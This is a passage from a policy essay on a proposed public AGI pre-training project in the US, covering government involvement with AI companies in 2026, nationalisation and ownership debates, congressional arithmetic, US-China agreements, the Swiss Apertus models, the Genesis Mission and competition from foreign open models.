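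People also expect the companies to be forced to merge for national security reasons. One reader of the 2024 note agreed that the US government would probably take control of AGI development, but did not expect it to combine the companies. It could instead use emergency powers, pass new laws, or just send each company an official who asks to be kept informed, with the implied threat of a takeover if the company refuses.

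Another reader gave a good reason to work on the design even if a merger is unlikely. The President and a few advisers would probably decide whether to centralise, and outsiders would have little influence over them. More junior officials, who are easier to reach and have more time to listen, would work out the details. A detailed plan for a limited project could therefore be useful even to people who would oppose any single project.

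### What governments wanted in late 2026

In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The Trump administration has since become much more involved with AI companies, but it has left them separate.

The September accord is voluntary. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. These measures might make several developers safer, but they do not restrict who may train a model.

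The administration's new bodies take a similar approach. In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). A month later, the Justice Department set up a task force to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in the announcement that development would "continue to be powered by American innovators", quoted in Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

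Trump is more open to the government owning part of the companies. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in June that Trump and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders were both interested in partial public ownership. Trump later said he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. His model was the government's 2025 investment in the chipmaker Intel, in which it bought about 9.9% of the shares for $8.9 billion but got no seat on the board. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5%, which would be worth about $62 billion at the valuation it is seeking. A stake like this would give the public some of the profits without limiting what the company does. It would also give the government a financial reason to let the company keep growing.

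Some commentators want to go further. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), Ackerman compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction that rich owners should not control. Days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he opposed paying those owners a fair price. Refusing to do so would conflict with the Fifth Amendment. The R Street Institute opposes public control and ownership in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noting that earlier advances in communications led to similar demands.

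Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes proposals based on the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public company that Congress set up in 1933 to develop the region's power and waterways. These proposals would give the government a larger role in managing computing, electricity, data and some sensitive AI models. Other people want "golden shares", which would let governments veto decisions that threatened public safety. The Authority resembles the limited project in that it generates electricity and sells most of it through local power companies, but it never had a national monopoly on generating power.

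Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They have promised to investigate AI companies, but some incoming committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI because it might reduce their influence. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans to support a pre-training project. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, which is 11 more senators and up to 31 more representatives than the Democrats have.

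International plans face further obstacles. MacAskill's design would require the US to share votes with eight allies, but at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Chinese President Xi Jinping called for China and the US to coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-linked newspaper.

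The two governments have made some progress. They agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that both leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. A safety channel could help during an accident, but neither agreement would slow training in either country.

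### Public models that already exist

Switzerland has already tried public pre-training with wide distribution. In September 2025, two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a family of language models with publicly available weights, training methods and data sources. The telephone company Swisscom offers the models to businesses, though the state owns most of Swisscom. Anyone else can download the models, adapt them and sell products based on them.

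Apertus is far from the frontier. Its larger version has 70 billion weights and trained on about 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations per weight per token:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about 1/160 of the 10²⁷ FLOP at which MacAskill's treaty would require approval. Apertus also differs from the limited project because it has no monopoly and its developers did the general post-training as well as the pre-training. Apertus shows that public institutions can build a usable model and let companies distribute it. But a small model with open weights raises few of the problems of security, pricing and power that make the limited project difficult.

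The US government's Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is larger, but its purpose is to speed up scientific research. The Department of Energy is to connect the supercomputers and data of its national laboratories and use them to train scientific models and AI agents. Twenty-four organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had signed agreements to take part by the end of that year.

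Under the Genesis Mission, companies supply many of the models and tools to public laboratories, and they remain free to train whatever they like. In the limited project, a public body would instead build general-purpose models and supply them to companies. The mission could still give a future project a head start. A machine planned for Argonne National Laboratory would have 100,000 Nvidia chips, and a frontier pre-training run needs tens or hundreds of thousands. The laboratories also have experience of secret work. But they have not pre-trained a general-purpose model that competes with those of the leading companies, so the project would need the companies' staff.

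### Foreign developers and open models

A US ban would not stop China from training frontier models, and it might not cover the whole West. Davidson and Hadshar assume that no plausible AGI developers exist outside the US and China, and count Google DeepMind as American because most of its data centres are in the US. If a strong developer emerged in Europe, or an American one moved its researchers abroad, other governments would have to pass their own bans.

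The US has some influence over foreign training because it controls exports of the most advanced chips. On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using them through data centres in other countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. It could use similar rules against an American company that tried to avoid a ban by training overseas. These rules would become less effective as China improved its own chips. Trump has also suggested letting China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

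Open models are harder to control. Nobody can recall the copies of Kimi K2.5 already downloaded, and a company could keep training the model without asking the project for one. If downstream companies switched to Chinese open models, their customers would use models that the project had not pre-trained or tested, and the project would lose income it might need to pay for training.

Congress could forbid American companies to use foreign models, but that would increase the project's power over them. It could instead allow these models and require the same catastrophic-risk tests for any advanced model that a company sells in the US, wherever it was trained. Companies could then switch to a foreign model if the project overcharged them. The tests would not stop anyone from running an untested model privately, and foreign developers would still be racing the project to build the next advanced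 model.
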